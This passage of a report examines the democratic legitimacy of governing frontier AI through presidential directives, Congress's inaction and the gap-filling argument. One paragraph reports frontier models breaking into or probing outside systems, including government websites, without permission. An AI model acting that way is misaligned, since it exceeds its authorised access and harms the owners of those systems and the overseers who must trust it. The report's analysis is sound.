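# Democratic legitimacy costs of governing frontier AI through presidential directives

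## Presidential directives on frontier AI and what democratic legitimacy requires

A presidential directive is any instrument that the president of the United States, or an official acting for the White House, uses to set policy without a new statute. Since 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have relied mainly on directives to govern frontier models, the AI models at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, but it has passed narrower laws, such as the Take It Down Act of May 2025, on nonconsensual intimate images. AI Law Wiki's *United States Federal Authorities* lists that act as the first federal statute aimed specifically at AI-generated content.

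The directives take four forms: executive orders, national security memoranda, letters from cabinet departments, and voluntary accords. They differ in who signs them, whom they bind, whether the public can read them, and what gives them force, so an objection on democratic grounds that applies to one form may not apply to another.

### Four kinds of directive

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* explains that orders are numbered, appear in the Federal Register (the government's daily journal) and cite the authority on which the president relies. That citation can be very general. Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2, 2026, on AI security, opens with standard wording that invokes the Constitution and the laws of the United States, but names no statute as its basis, according to the Federal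 Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026).

An executive order gives the president no new power. It binds officials who answer to him, though sometimes not all of them. Biden, for example, left independent regulatory agencies out of the definition of "agency" in Executive Order 14110, which he signed on October 30, 2023 (Federal Register, 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*). An order affects companies only if an agency uses statutory power over them, they sell to the government, or they cooperate voluntarily. Outsiders cannot enforce an order either. Trump's June order ends with a clause disclaiming any right enforceable in court against the government.

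Presidential orders on AI vary considerably in weight. In December 2025, Trump directed agencies to challenge state AI laws that he considered onerous, in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026) is mostly about vocabulary. Trump told agencies to call AI "super intelligence" and gave his science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

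The next president can undo any of these directives by signing a new order. Trump rescinded Biden's order on January 20, 2025, through Executive Order 14148, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Engaging with AI Executive Orders*. AI Law Wiki dates the revocation three days later, but that is the date of a separate order, Executive Order 14179 (Federal Register, 2025). In that order, Trump told senior officials to end the measures that Biden's administration had adopted on advanced AI, according to Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026).

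Like an executive order, a national security memorandum carries the president's signature and instructs the executive branch, but it is addressed to the officials who run defense, intelligence and related work. It draws on the same powers, with more emphasis on the president's role as commander in chief. The practical difference is that a president may keep all or part of a memorandum from the public by classifying it.

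The memorandum now in force on AI is National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which Trump addressed to fifteen officials, from the secretary of state to the national cyber director. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the Biden administration had issued in October 2024, as Fudan University's *From Industry Deregulation to Security Integration* (2026) notes. Klare dates NSPM-11 to June 6, 2026, but the official record, the Office of the Federal Register's *National Security Presidential Memorandum on Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), gives June 5, which this report uses. Most of the memorandum's deadlines fall 90 or 120 days after that date, on September 3 or October 3, 2026.

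In the White House's publicly released *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), Trump told the "national security enterprise" to adopt the most advanced commercial models quickly and from several vendors. The phrase covers the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War), the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems. He ordered an update to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons and a new policy for AI in national security systems. He also barred the enterprise from using AI to censor speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unlawful surveillance.

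The memorandum is addressed only to officials, but it gives the government considerable leverage over private companies through procurement. Officials must ensure, by contract clauses or other means, that no vendor can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which the military depends. As far as the law permits, they must also end contracts with companies that have repeatedly acted against the memorandum's policy. Klare connects this with a dispute in February 2026, when Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, insisted that the Defense Department not use Claude to control autonomous weapons or conduct mass surveillance of US citizens. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded by declaring the company a "supply chain risk".

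A department letter can bind a company directly. A cabinet secretary or a subordinate signs it, using power that Congress gave the department by statute. The type that matters for frontier AI is the is-informed letter, a private letter from the Commerce Department telling one company that it now needs a license for a given export. Anthropic received one on June 12, 2026, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and covering its Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Commerce invoked the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*. The government did not publicize the letter, Just Security noted at the time, and customers learned of it from Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend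 access* (2026). Commerce also eased the restrictions by letter. It exempted a list of approved recipients on June 26, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), and dropped the license requirement on June 30, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026).

A cabinet secretary's letter counts as a presidential directive when the White House directs it. Formally, the letter is the secretary's act. The secretary signs it under powers that statute gives the department, and many such letters are routine business in which the White House takes no part. But the secretary serves at the president's pleasure, and a president who can get a result by asking for it has made the policy, even if the secretary signs the letter.

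The evidence of a White House role in the June letter is press reporting. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* recounts a Wall Street Journal report that traced the letter to concerns Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised with the White House. Undersecretary Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of Commerce that runs export controls, would neither confirm nor deny the report about Jassy, according to S&P Global. But he said the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" and attributed it to the government's own evaluation of the risks. Both accounts could be true, since a call can prompt an evaluation. Counting the letter as presidential therefore depends on a White House role that Kessler did not concede. But if such letters were left out, a president could avoid every question about directives by having a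 secretary sign them.

A voluntary accord has no legal force. Companies make public promises to the White House, and only their reputations and their dealings with the government give them reason to comply. In July 2023, the Biden White House announced non-binding commitments from seven companies, which applied only to models more capable than those then available, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16*. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed a two-page accord with executives of six companies, posted it on Truth Social and called it morally binding, according to Mascellino (2026), *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

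The administration has since added some formal structure to the accord. An AI task force adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). On December 3 its members met with the companies and agreed on dates for hiring auditors and taking other steps, and the White House then published the dates on X. The pledges remain voluntary (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*), but a company that wants to keep federal contracts or get export licenses may feel pressure to make them. (Mascellino reports that Elon Musk signed for xAI, while Stan and a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, list SpaceX.)

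### Directives from October 2023 to December 2026

| Date | Kind | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 30, 2023 | Executive order | Biden signs Executive Order 14110 on safe, secure and trustworthy AI | Federal Register |
| October 2024 | Security memorandum | Biden administration issues National Security Memorandum 25 | Fudan University |
| January 20, 2025 | Executive order | Trump rescinds Executive Order 14110 | Future of Life Institute |
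| January 23, 2025 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14179 on removing barriers to AI leadership | Federal Register |
| July 23, 2025 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14319 on ideological content in AI that agencies buy | AI Law Wiki |
| December 11, 2025 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14365 against state AI laws | Federal Register |
| June 2, 2026 | Executive order | Trump signs Executive Order 14409 on AI innovation and security | Federal Register |
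| June 5, 2026 | Security memorandum | Trump issues NSPM-11 | Office of the Federal Register |
| June 12, 2026 | Department letter | Commerce requires a license for exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models | Mayer Brown |
| June 26, 2026 | Department letter | Commerce exempts listed recipients of Mythos 5 | Axios |
| June 30, 2026 | Department letter | Commerce ends the license requirement | Cyber Security News |
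| September 29, 2026 | Executive order | Trump tells agencies to call AI "super intelligence" | Stanciuc |
| September 29, 2026 | Voluntary accord | Trump and six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Mascellino |
| Mid-October 2026 | Follow-up to accord | AI task force adopts its charter | Gold |
| December 3, 2026 | Follow-up to accord | Six companies accept deadlines of December 31, 2026, and January 31, 2027 | Stan |

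### Legality, public acceptance and legitimacy

People who call a government decision illegitimate may mean that it breaks the law, that the public does not accept it, or that the government had no right to make it in that way. The legal scholar Richard Fallon distinguished these legal, sociological and moral senses in *Legitimacy and the Constitution* (2005), and much confusion about directives comes from switching between them.

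Courts decide questions of legality. Lawyers dispute, for instance, whether the export regulations cover an AI model, as the June letter assumed, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains some of the difficulties. A judge could rule for the government on that point without settling whether a company should learn its duties from an unpublished letter. Similarly, an accord that compels nobody can hardly exceed the president's legal powers, but its legality does little to show whether a president and six executives were the right people to settle its terms.

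The sociologist Max Weber studied legitimacy as public acceptance, meaning the belief of the governed that they ought to obey. Surveys can measure this belief, but obedience alone is a poor guide to it. Anthropic disabled both models for all its customers to comply with the June letter, while disputing the government's grounds for it. A policy's popularity also does not show whether the president issued it by a good procedure.

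A decision is legitimate in the moral sense if it was made in a way that gives citizens, including those who oppose it, good reason to treat it as binding. A legitimacy cost is the loss of legitimacy in this sense that comes from how a policy is made, whether or not the policy is good. A directive can therefore have a legitimacy cost and still be worth issuing. The fair comparison is with the ordinary American alternatives, a statute or an agency rule that has gone through public comment. Those have faults too, since members of Congress also bargain behind closed doors and write favors for particular firms into law.

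### Five demands

The moral standard has five requirements: authorization, deliberation, public reasons, accountability, and equal treatment under general rules. NSPM-11 is useful for illustrating them because its public text is detailed and it does well on some of them.

Authorization means that a policymaker's power comes from the voters, through the Constitution or a statute. Trump has a strong claim to authorization for most of NSPM-11, in which he told his own subordinates what to buy and how to use it. A president's claim is weaker when a directive governs private companies rather than officials, and weaker still if the statute he relies on was passed for another purpose.

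Deliberation means that the people a decision affects and those who know the subject should get a hearing before it takes effect, and that opponents should have a real chance to change the outcome. Biden included a mild version of this in Executive Order 14110, which directed agencies to consider, where feasible, the views of industry, academia, civil society and labor unions. Trump also required plenty of consultation in NSPM-11, but nearly all of it is among officials. Companies are involved as suppliers and security partners, and agencies don't have to invite public comment at any step.

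A government also owes citizens who opposed a decision reasons they can check and contest. Trump opens NSPM-11 by claiming that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with undue bureaucracy and left the military dependent on single vendors, which readers can dispute. But he also called for a classified annex within 90 days, and the public cannot assess the reasons for instructions it is not allowed to read. There is a serious defense of such secrecy, since publishing the weak points of military AI would help an adversary. Where that defense holds, the government still owes its reasons to a substitute audience outside the executive branch, such as the intelligence committees of Congress.

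Accountability requires that people outside the decision-maker's circle can find out what he did, question him about it, and reverse it or penalize him for it. NSPM-11 looks weaker on this standard. Agency heads may waive the rule on ending contracts for up to a year at a time. They must report each waiver in writing within 30 days, but the reports go to two of the president's assistants. The memorandum does not require them to report waivers to Congress, and it contains the same clause disclaiming enforceable rights as the June order. The best reply is that a single signature makes it easier to assign blame than in a legislature of 535 voting members.

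Equal treatment means that similar companies face similar rules, preferably written before officials knew whom they would affect. The Constitution's ban on bills of attainder, laws in which a legislature punishes a named person without a trial, rests on a related idea. On paper, the contract rule in NSPM-11 meets this standard because it covers any vendor with the relevant pattern of conduct. But the quarrel with Anthropic behind the rule gives some reason to doubt that it does in practice. So does the power to grant waivers one company at a time, though much depends on how agencies use that power. An is-informed letter names a single company by design, which may be right if only that company has the dangerous product and a rival with a similar model would get the same letter.

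A directive can meet one demand well and another badly. The September accord needed little authorization, and anyone can read it, but six companies made the promises in it and nobody else had a vote. The June letter rested on a statute but had no official public text. People who agree on these facts may still reach different verdicts, depending on how they think the demands combine. If the demands can be traded off against one another, wide consultation and published reasons can partly make up for a doubtful legal basis. They cannot if authorization is a precondition, because explaining a policy well does not give the president the power to make it.

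## The argument that an elected president may act when Congress does not

Presidents who make policy without a new statute often defend themselves by pointing at Congress. Barack Obama turned the defense into a slogan, "We Can't Wait", in October 2011, after Republicans had blocked his jobs bill. Its general form is the gap-filling argument, the claim that an elected president may legitimately make policy where Congress has not acted and delay would do harm. Writers on executive power have worked out the parts of it over more than three centuries. Put together, they make five premises:

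1. Serious harm is near enough that waiting is dangerous.
2. Congress cannot pass a law in time.
3. The whole nation elects the president, so he can claim to act for it.
4. Voters can punish him if he chooses badly.
5. Congress can still overrule him by passing a law.

If all five are true, a directive is a stopgap with some democratic backing, and it may be worth the loss of legitimacy. Danger and delay alone would not justify it, because they would equally justify action by a competent general. Winning an election alone would not justify it either, because a president could then ignore Congress whenever he liked.

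### Danger and delay

The classic argument for letting an executive act before the legislature does is in chapter 14 of Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1690). Locke defined "prerogative" as a ruler's power to act for the public good without a law, and sometimes against one. In his example, stopping a fire from spreading may require pulling down an innocent neighbor's house, which a strict reading of the law would forbid. He argued that legislators cannot foresee every such accident, and that an assembly may be out of session, or too large and slow to respond.

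Locke put limits on this power that its modern defenders sometimes leave out. He argued that the ruler's discretion lasts only until the legislature can conveniently meet and deal with the matter, and that the people may restrict prerogative by positive law. He also called the legislature the one supreme power, to which all others are subordinate. Locke was writing about kings who decided when Parliament sat and could leave it unsummoned for years. Congress sits for much of every year, and its leaders can call members back. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, suggested doing so if an AI catastrophe struck before the 2026 election, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026).

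Alexander Hamilton used speed as an argument for a single president in Federalist No. 70, one of the essays written in 1787 and 1788 to support ratifying the Constitution. One man, he wrote, acts with more "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch" than a group. But he was arguing against an executive council, not for a president who makes up for a slow legislature. He also wrote that haste in a legislature is more often an evil than a benefit, and that quarrels between its parties make for more careful decisions. On Hamilton's view, then, a long debate in Congress about AI is a fault only if people come to harm while it goes on.

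The law professors Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule gave a much bolder version in *The Executive Unbound* (2011). They argued that legislators come late to a crisis, know less about it than the executive branch does, and end up approving most of what the president wants. Their main examples are the September 11 attacks and the 2008 financial crash. Frontier AI fits the pattern in one respect, because the companies and a few federal testers know far more than members of Congress about what unreleased models can do. But neither episode is good evidence that Congress cannot vote quickly. Both chambers voted to authorize military force three days after the September 11 attacks, and Congress passed the bank rescue about two weeks after the Treasury asked for it, though Posner and Vermeule would reply that Congress acted largely on the president's terms.

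Jody Freeman and David Spence made a more modest argument that does not depend on an emergency in *Old Statutes, New Problems* (2014). They observed that when Congress stops updating its laws, agencies have to fit old statutes to problems the drafters never considered, as with climate change and electricity markets. They thought agencies generally did this with care because the White House, the courts and Congress oversaw them. This argument supports action by a specialist agency that works under a statute and can be challenged in court. It gives less support to a president who announces a policy and leaves officials to find the legal basis afterwards.

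Whether the danger from frontier AI is near enough to justify a president acting without Congress is partly a question of fact, and some harm has already happened. *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI's Worst Harms* (Associated Press, 2026) describes unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI disclosed that their models had broken into or probed outside systems without permission, and OpenAI's had reached US and Australian government websites, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on September 25. In a November 19 letter, Senator John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, cited expert warnings of a catastrophic incident in the short term (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2026).

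Trump, however, does not accept this account of the danger. In mid-September 2026 he called the issue a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy", according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). House Speaker Mike Johnson said more mildly that industry fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated. A president cannot easily justify a directive by a danger he says does not exist. But he can dismiss talk of extinction and still worry about hacking, and his Commerce Department treated Anthropic's models as a security risk in June. He can also cite the danger of the United States falling behind China, as Johnson and other Republicans often do. That might justify directives that speed up AI development, such as the January 2025 order on removing barriers, but not directives that restrict it.

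### What an election authorizes

Modern defenders of presidential policymaking draw heavily on *Presidential Administration* (Kagan 2001), by Elena Kagan, who worked in Bill Clinton's White House and is now a Supreme Court justice. Kagan used the title phrase for a system in which the president directs what agencies do and claims the results as his own policy. Clinton's staff reviewed draft rules, as Ronald Reagan's had, but Clinton also sent agency heads written orders to take particular steps and then announced the results himself. Kagan noted that he relied on these methods more once Republicans controlled Congress and his own bills had little chance of passing.

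Kagan's democratic argument starts from the fact that everyone knows the president, but few people know who wrote a regulation. If the president publicly takes ownership of a rule, voters know whom to thank or blame. Because he answers to a national electorate, he also has more reason than an agency chief to serve broad interests over those of a single industry. Kagan concluded that presidential control makes the bureaucracy more transparent and responsive, and gives regulation some energy. Bohm (2018) credits her article with making the president's accountability to the whole electorate central to the debate.

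This argument works only if the president publicly takes responsibility for the decision. Trump did so with the September accord, which he signed and posted under his own name. The argument fits the Commerce Department's June letter to Anthropic much less well, because the letter is unpublished and the White House's role in it is unconfirmed. If a president directs a decision that a cabinet secretary signs, the president has the control Kagan described without the visibility she used to justify it.

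Kagan's theory also assumes that Congress has granted a power by statute. It concerns who inside the executive branch may use that power, not whether the president may regulate where Congress has granted none. Even the narrower point is disputed. Strauss (2007), in *Overseer, or "The Decider"?*, placed Kagan between two camps. Some lawyers hold that the Constitution itself lets the president make any decision that Congress gives to an executive official. Kagan held that it does not, but that courts should presume Congress wanted the president to have that power. Strauss belongs to the opposite camp, which holds that the president is only an overseer unless a statute gives him the decision directly. The president may ask for reports, argue his case and dismiss the official, but the official named in the statute has to decide.

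This distinction matters even though the president can fire a cabinet secretary. A secretary who must decide in her own name, and then explain the decision to a congressional committee, has some reason to resist a poorly justified order, and a president who fires her for resisting faces public criticism. When Undersecretary Jeffrey Kessler attributed the June letter to the government's own evaluation, he implied that his department had made the decision.

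Legal Planet's *Rethinking Presidential Administration* (2021) raises two concerns about the White House taking over, that the expertise of agency staff may be lost and that the laws Congress passed may no longer be actively enforced. Nobody in the White House knows as much about air pollution as the agency that studies it, and probably nobody there knows as much about frontier models as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests them. In a paper for a symposium on how well Kagan's article has lasted, Pierce (2026) describes the Clinton approach that Kagan defended as "highly personal and overtly political".

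In *Myth of the Presidential Mandate* (1990), the political scientist Robert Dahl disputed the more basic assumption that winning an election shows public support for a president's policies. An election shows which candidate won but not why people voted for him, so a president who says that voters endorsed a particular policy is usually guessing. Many presidents also win without a majority of the popular vote, as Trump did in 2024 with 49.8%.

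Frontier AI supports Dahl's argument fairly well. Americans elected Biden in November 2020, two years before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so they cannot have had his 2023 order on advanced models in mind. Trump has a better claim for one of his directives. The 2024 Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump revoked it on his first day in office. But he did not campaign on export licenses for a company's chatbot or on an accord with six chief executives, and he could hardly have done so, because the models concerned did not yet exist.

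Members of Congress have no clearer mandates on AI than the president, but they are more numerous and varied. A law needs majorities in two chambers whose members come from different places and, in the Senate, from different election years, so people who voted against the president are also represented. Jerry Mashaw and David Berke discuss this difficulty in *Presidential Administration in a Regime of Separated Powers* (2018), with examples from the Obama administration and the start of Trump's. A British prime minister normally has a majority in the House of Commons to pass a policy, but an American president may not have one in Congress, and the voters who chose him also chose a Congress to make the laws. On this view, his election gives him the powers of a president, including the veto, but no share of Congress's powers when Congress is not using them.

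A defender of directives can answer that someone will set the rules for frontier models until Congress acts, and that if the president does not, company executives, whom nobody elected, will. Senator Chris Van Hollen of Maryland makes a similar point in *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan* (Giella, 2026), where he calls for the American people, not "a small handful of tech leaders", to decide how AI develops. Van Hollen wants Congress to decide, but if it won't, an elected president has a better claim to do so than a company's chief executive. The September accord makes only limited use of that claim, since the companies agreed to its terms and remain free to break them.

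### Punishment and reversal

Hamilton thought that a single executive would be easier to hold responsible than a council, whose members could blame one another. Posner and Vermeule relied on the same idea. They believed that law does little to restrain a modern president, but that public opinion and elections do a good deal.

Since 1951, however, the Twenty-second Amendment has barred anyone from being elected president more than twice. Trump began his second term in January 2025, so he has signed all of that term's AI directives while ineligible for re-election. In Federalist No. 72, Hamilton opposed term limits partly because a president with no hope of re-election would have less reason to behave well. Biden could still run again when he signed his AI order, and Trump revoked it after Biden's party lost the White House in 2024. That was a form of electoral accountability, although AI surely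 decided few votes.

A second-term president still has reasons to care what voters think. He wants allies in Congress, a successor from his own party and a good reputation. Voters punished his party in November 2026. Democrats won the Senate and at least 258 House seats, their best House result since 1992 (Associated Press, *Democrats clinch House majority of at least 258 seats, largest since 1992*, 2026). In an NBC News exit poll, 56% of voters rated AI and data centers as a crucial or major influence on their choice for Congress (Hickok and Rotenberg, *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, 2026).

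Dahl's caution also applies here. The pollsters asked about AI and data centers together, and 76% of voters opposed a new data center in their own community, so many of the 56% may have been thinking about electricity bills rather than frontier models. Voters also punished Republican legislators, while the president who issued the directives remains in office until January 2029.

That leaves Congress as the check. Congress can override a directive by passing a law, but if the president vetoes it, supporters need two-thirds of each chamber. This check is hard to reconcile with the premise that Congress cannot act in time. A Congress too slow and divided to write AI rules will usually be unable to undo the president's, and he gains by moving first because his policy stands until a large majority agrees to remove it. Both premises could still be true, since Congress might need two years to reach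 agreement and then correct a poor directive, which would be better than leaving it in place. But a president who stresses that Congress is paralyzed weakens his own assurance that Congress can overrule him.

### What Congress did between 2023 and December 2026

Members of Congress proposed AI legislation, but Congress did not pass a general law on frontier models. In 2023 Senator Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, organized nine "AI Insight Forums", at which technology executives and others briefed senators in private. Merve Hickok and Marc Rotenberg write that the forums led to a report with much about new funding and little about guardrails. Bills to protect elections from deceptive AI, set safeguards for high-risk systems and protect personal data failed despite support in both parties. Schumer said Republicans had walked away from negotiations.

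Hickok and Rotenberg partly blame Congress's failure to pass a law on closed meetings, which they think left the press and the public with little idea of what the bills were for. They work for an advocacy group that had objected to the format in June 2023, and they cannot show that open hearings would have produced a law. But their account weakens the usual contrast between an open legislature and a secretive White House, because for much of that period Congress was also doing its most important work on AI in private with company executives.

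Republicans already held the House, and in January 2025 they took over the Senate as well. Their leaders mostly promoted AI development and declined to pass limits on it, according to Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026). Democrats were also divided. In the spring of 2026, a leading House Democrat undercut a draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, as Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes. The draft called for large developers to publish their plans for handling catastrophic risks. It would also have overridden state laws on AI development for three years, which put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

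Congress probably came closest to acting on frontier safety in September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning about extinction. On September 10, senators from both parties expected to introduce a bill within about a week (Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*). Negotiators were considering a "duty of care", under which the commerce secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, 2026, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*). A day later they were again arguing over how far the bill should go (Gold, 2026, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*).

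Among other senators, Republican John Kennedy wanted an AI "kill switch", Bernie Sanders wanted a ban on superintelligence, and Republican Josh Hawley had a testing bill, but none of these proposals had a date for a vote, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen. John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*. Hawley and his Democratic co-sponsor, Richard Blumenthal, pressed congressional leaders for a vote date, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. By September 16, the window to act before the midterms was "essentially shut", according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress' AI safety window is closing*. At the end of the month, Commerce Committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar confirmed that their talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.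 Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait until the session after the election.

On September 29, the day Trump signed his accord with the companies, Senator Mark Warner of Virginia asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI safety board in the Commerce Department. He sought unanimous consent, which skips committee work and a recorded vote but which any senator can block, and Cruz objected. Lau and colleagues note that Republican senators blocked two AI safety bills this way in September.

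These blocked bills are weaker evidence about what Congress can do than they seem. Cruz's objection does not show how a majority would have voted. He also argued on the merits that the bill gave the board and the department too much authority and that Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". Warner's bill did not yet have a number. Belmore (2026) reports in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill* that the Senate passed two other Warner bills at about the same time, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency. The Senate can act quickly when no senator objects. Cruz did object on frontier AI, and Republican leaders did not make time for a vote that would have shown how many others agreed with him. John Barrasso, the party's whip, cited a tight schedule and other priorities.

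In January 2027 Democrats will take over both chambers, with as many as 56 Senate seats by Hickenlooper's count. Bracy (2026) explains in *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny* that they will gain subpoena power and control of committee agendas. The Associated Press reports in *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026) that Senate Democrats are already debating how to set up guardrails quickly. Hickenlooper has suggested a select committee. Van Hollen, who is challenging Schumer for the leadership, would form a joint House-Senate committee and require independent evaluation of leading AI companies.

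Bracy contrasts progressives who want to curb superintelligence with moderates such as Representative Scott Peters, who found the discussion so far "pretty populist, pretty devoid of fact". Claims Journal notes that any bill from the new majority faces steep odds because President Trump has repeatedly dismissed mandatory rules. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment firm Raymond James, was more optimistic. He thought a crisis could build enough support to overcome Trump's opposition, or that Democrats could attach AI rules to bills that Congress must pass every year.

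### Whether the president helped to make the gap

If Trump's own opposition is a reason that Congress has passed nothing on frontier AI, he can't simply cite its inaction as grounds for acting alone.

There is plenty of evidence that the president opposes legislation. In September 2026 he posted that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies. Five days later he promised that his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. Johnson, who controls the House agenda, said that the companies could police themselves. After lunch at the White House on September 29, Johnson praised the companies' statement of principles but did not commit to any legislation. Party leaders rarely spend time on a bill that their own president may veto, and members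 who rely on his support have reason not to press them.

But Congress had failed to act in 2023 and 2024, when Biden was not blocking legislation. Biden asked for a data privacy law when he launched his AI order, and did not get one. Disputes over state laws and over how much power to give the Commerce Department would have divided the parties under any president. Trump has also supported some AI legislation: he signed the Take It Down Act and wanted Congress to override state AI laws. He seems to have worsened Congress's inaction but not caused it. From January 2027, with Democrats running both chambers, his veto may become the main obstacle to legislation.

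David Pozen's *Self-Help and the Separation of Powers* (2014) offers presidents a different excuse. Pozen, a law professor, compared disputes between the branches with disputes between states. In international law, a wronged state may respond with measures that would normally be unlawful, provided they are proportionate and meant to bring the other side back into compliance. Pozen observed that presidents sometimes reason in the same way. If senators refuse even to consider a nominee, for instance, the president might stretch his power to make appointments during a recess.

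That reasoning would justify presidential action only in response to wrongdoing by Congress. Refusing for years to perform a basic duty might count, but ordinary disagreement over a bill does not. In 2025 and 2026, Trump's allies controlled both chambers and mostly shared his view of AI regulation, so he had little obstruction to retaliate against. Biden had more reason to complain of Republican resistance, but his own party led the Senate.

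A president who thinks that Congress should act, and issues a directive until it does, is using something like Locke's prerogative, which is different from preferring that Congress not act. If a strong president were the only guardrail needed, as Trump claimed, governing by directive would be permanent. The accord he signed two weeks later is less absolute, since it allows that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps". Hawley, who approves of the administration's informal testing of AI models, asked for "a little more process around it". Trahan wanted responsibility for AI safety in a part of government "where the public can see it".

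### Silence and refusal

American lawyers have a standard way of asking how Congress's position affects a president's power. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against him by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result but wrote a separate opinion, which later courts have followed more closely than the main one. He sorted presidential actions into three categories:

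1. Congress has authorized the action, expressly or by implication. The president then has all his own power plus all that Congress can delegate, and he will usually win in court.
2. Congress has neither granted nor denied the power. The president can rely only on his own constitutional powers, in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight" where he and Congress may share authority or where nobody is sure who has it.
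3. The action goes against the express or implied will of Congress. The president's power is then "at its lowest ebb", because he has only his own powers minus whatever powers Congress has over the subject.

The gap-filling argument belongs in Jackson's "zone of twilight", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president authority. Jackson gave the argument some support, writing that congressional inertia may sometimes enable, if not invite, a president to act on his own responsibility. He thought the outcome would depend more on events than on abstract theories of law. For a department letter, the government will normally claim that Congress authorized the action, which is Jackson's first category, as Commerce did in June when it cited a statute. His categories barely apply to a voluntary accord, since nobody is claiming power to compel anything.

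Jackson put the steel seizure in the third category because Congress had passed several laws on when the government could take over private property, and Truman had not followed them. Justice Felix Frankfurter, also writing separately, stressed that Congress had considered giving presidents the power to seize plants in labor disputes when it rewrote the labor laws in 1947, and had decided against it. He thought this decision was as clear as an explicit ban.

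Congress may have passed no law because members never considered the question, because they wanted a law but could not agree on one, or because they considered a proposal and rejected it. Only the first two leave a gap in the ordinary sense. Courts have not always observed this distinction. In *Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981), which concerned President Jimmy Carter's settlement with Iran, the Supreme Court treated Jackson's categories as points on a spectrum and took a long history of congressional acquiescence as a kind of approval. That gives presidents an incentive to describe any congressional inaction as consent.

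The dispute over state AI laws is a test of this argument. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws. On July 1 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, and the bill became law without it. Supporters tried to add a similar measure to the annual defense bill that autumn and failed again. On December 11, 2025, Trump signed his executive order against state AI laws.

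The order's defenders can say that the 99 to 1 vote exaggerates how much senators disliked the moratorium. Cruz, who had championed it, voted to remove it once a compromise had collapsed and defeat was certain. One chamber cannot make law alone, and the House had voted the other way. Senators also rejected a statute that would have stopped states from enforcing their laws, but did not vote to forbid federal officials from opposing those laws by other means. On a strict reading, the order could still fall in the zone of twilight, or even in the first category where agencies use powers Congress has given them.

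Frankfurter's reasoning supports the opposite conclusion, since Congress considered the moratorium and left it out. A court might side with either view. The democratic question is easier than the legal one, because the gap-filling argument applies only where Congress has failed to deal with a matter. Congress dealt with this one twice in one year, and the president pursued a similar end after Congress had refused.

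## Statutes written for other purposes: defense production and export controls

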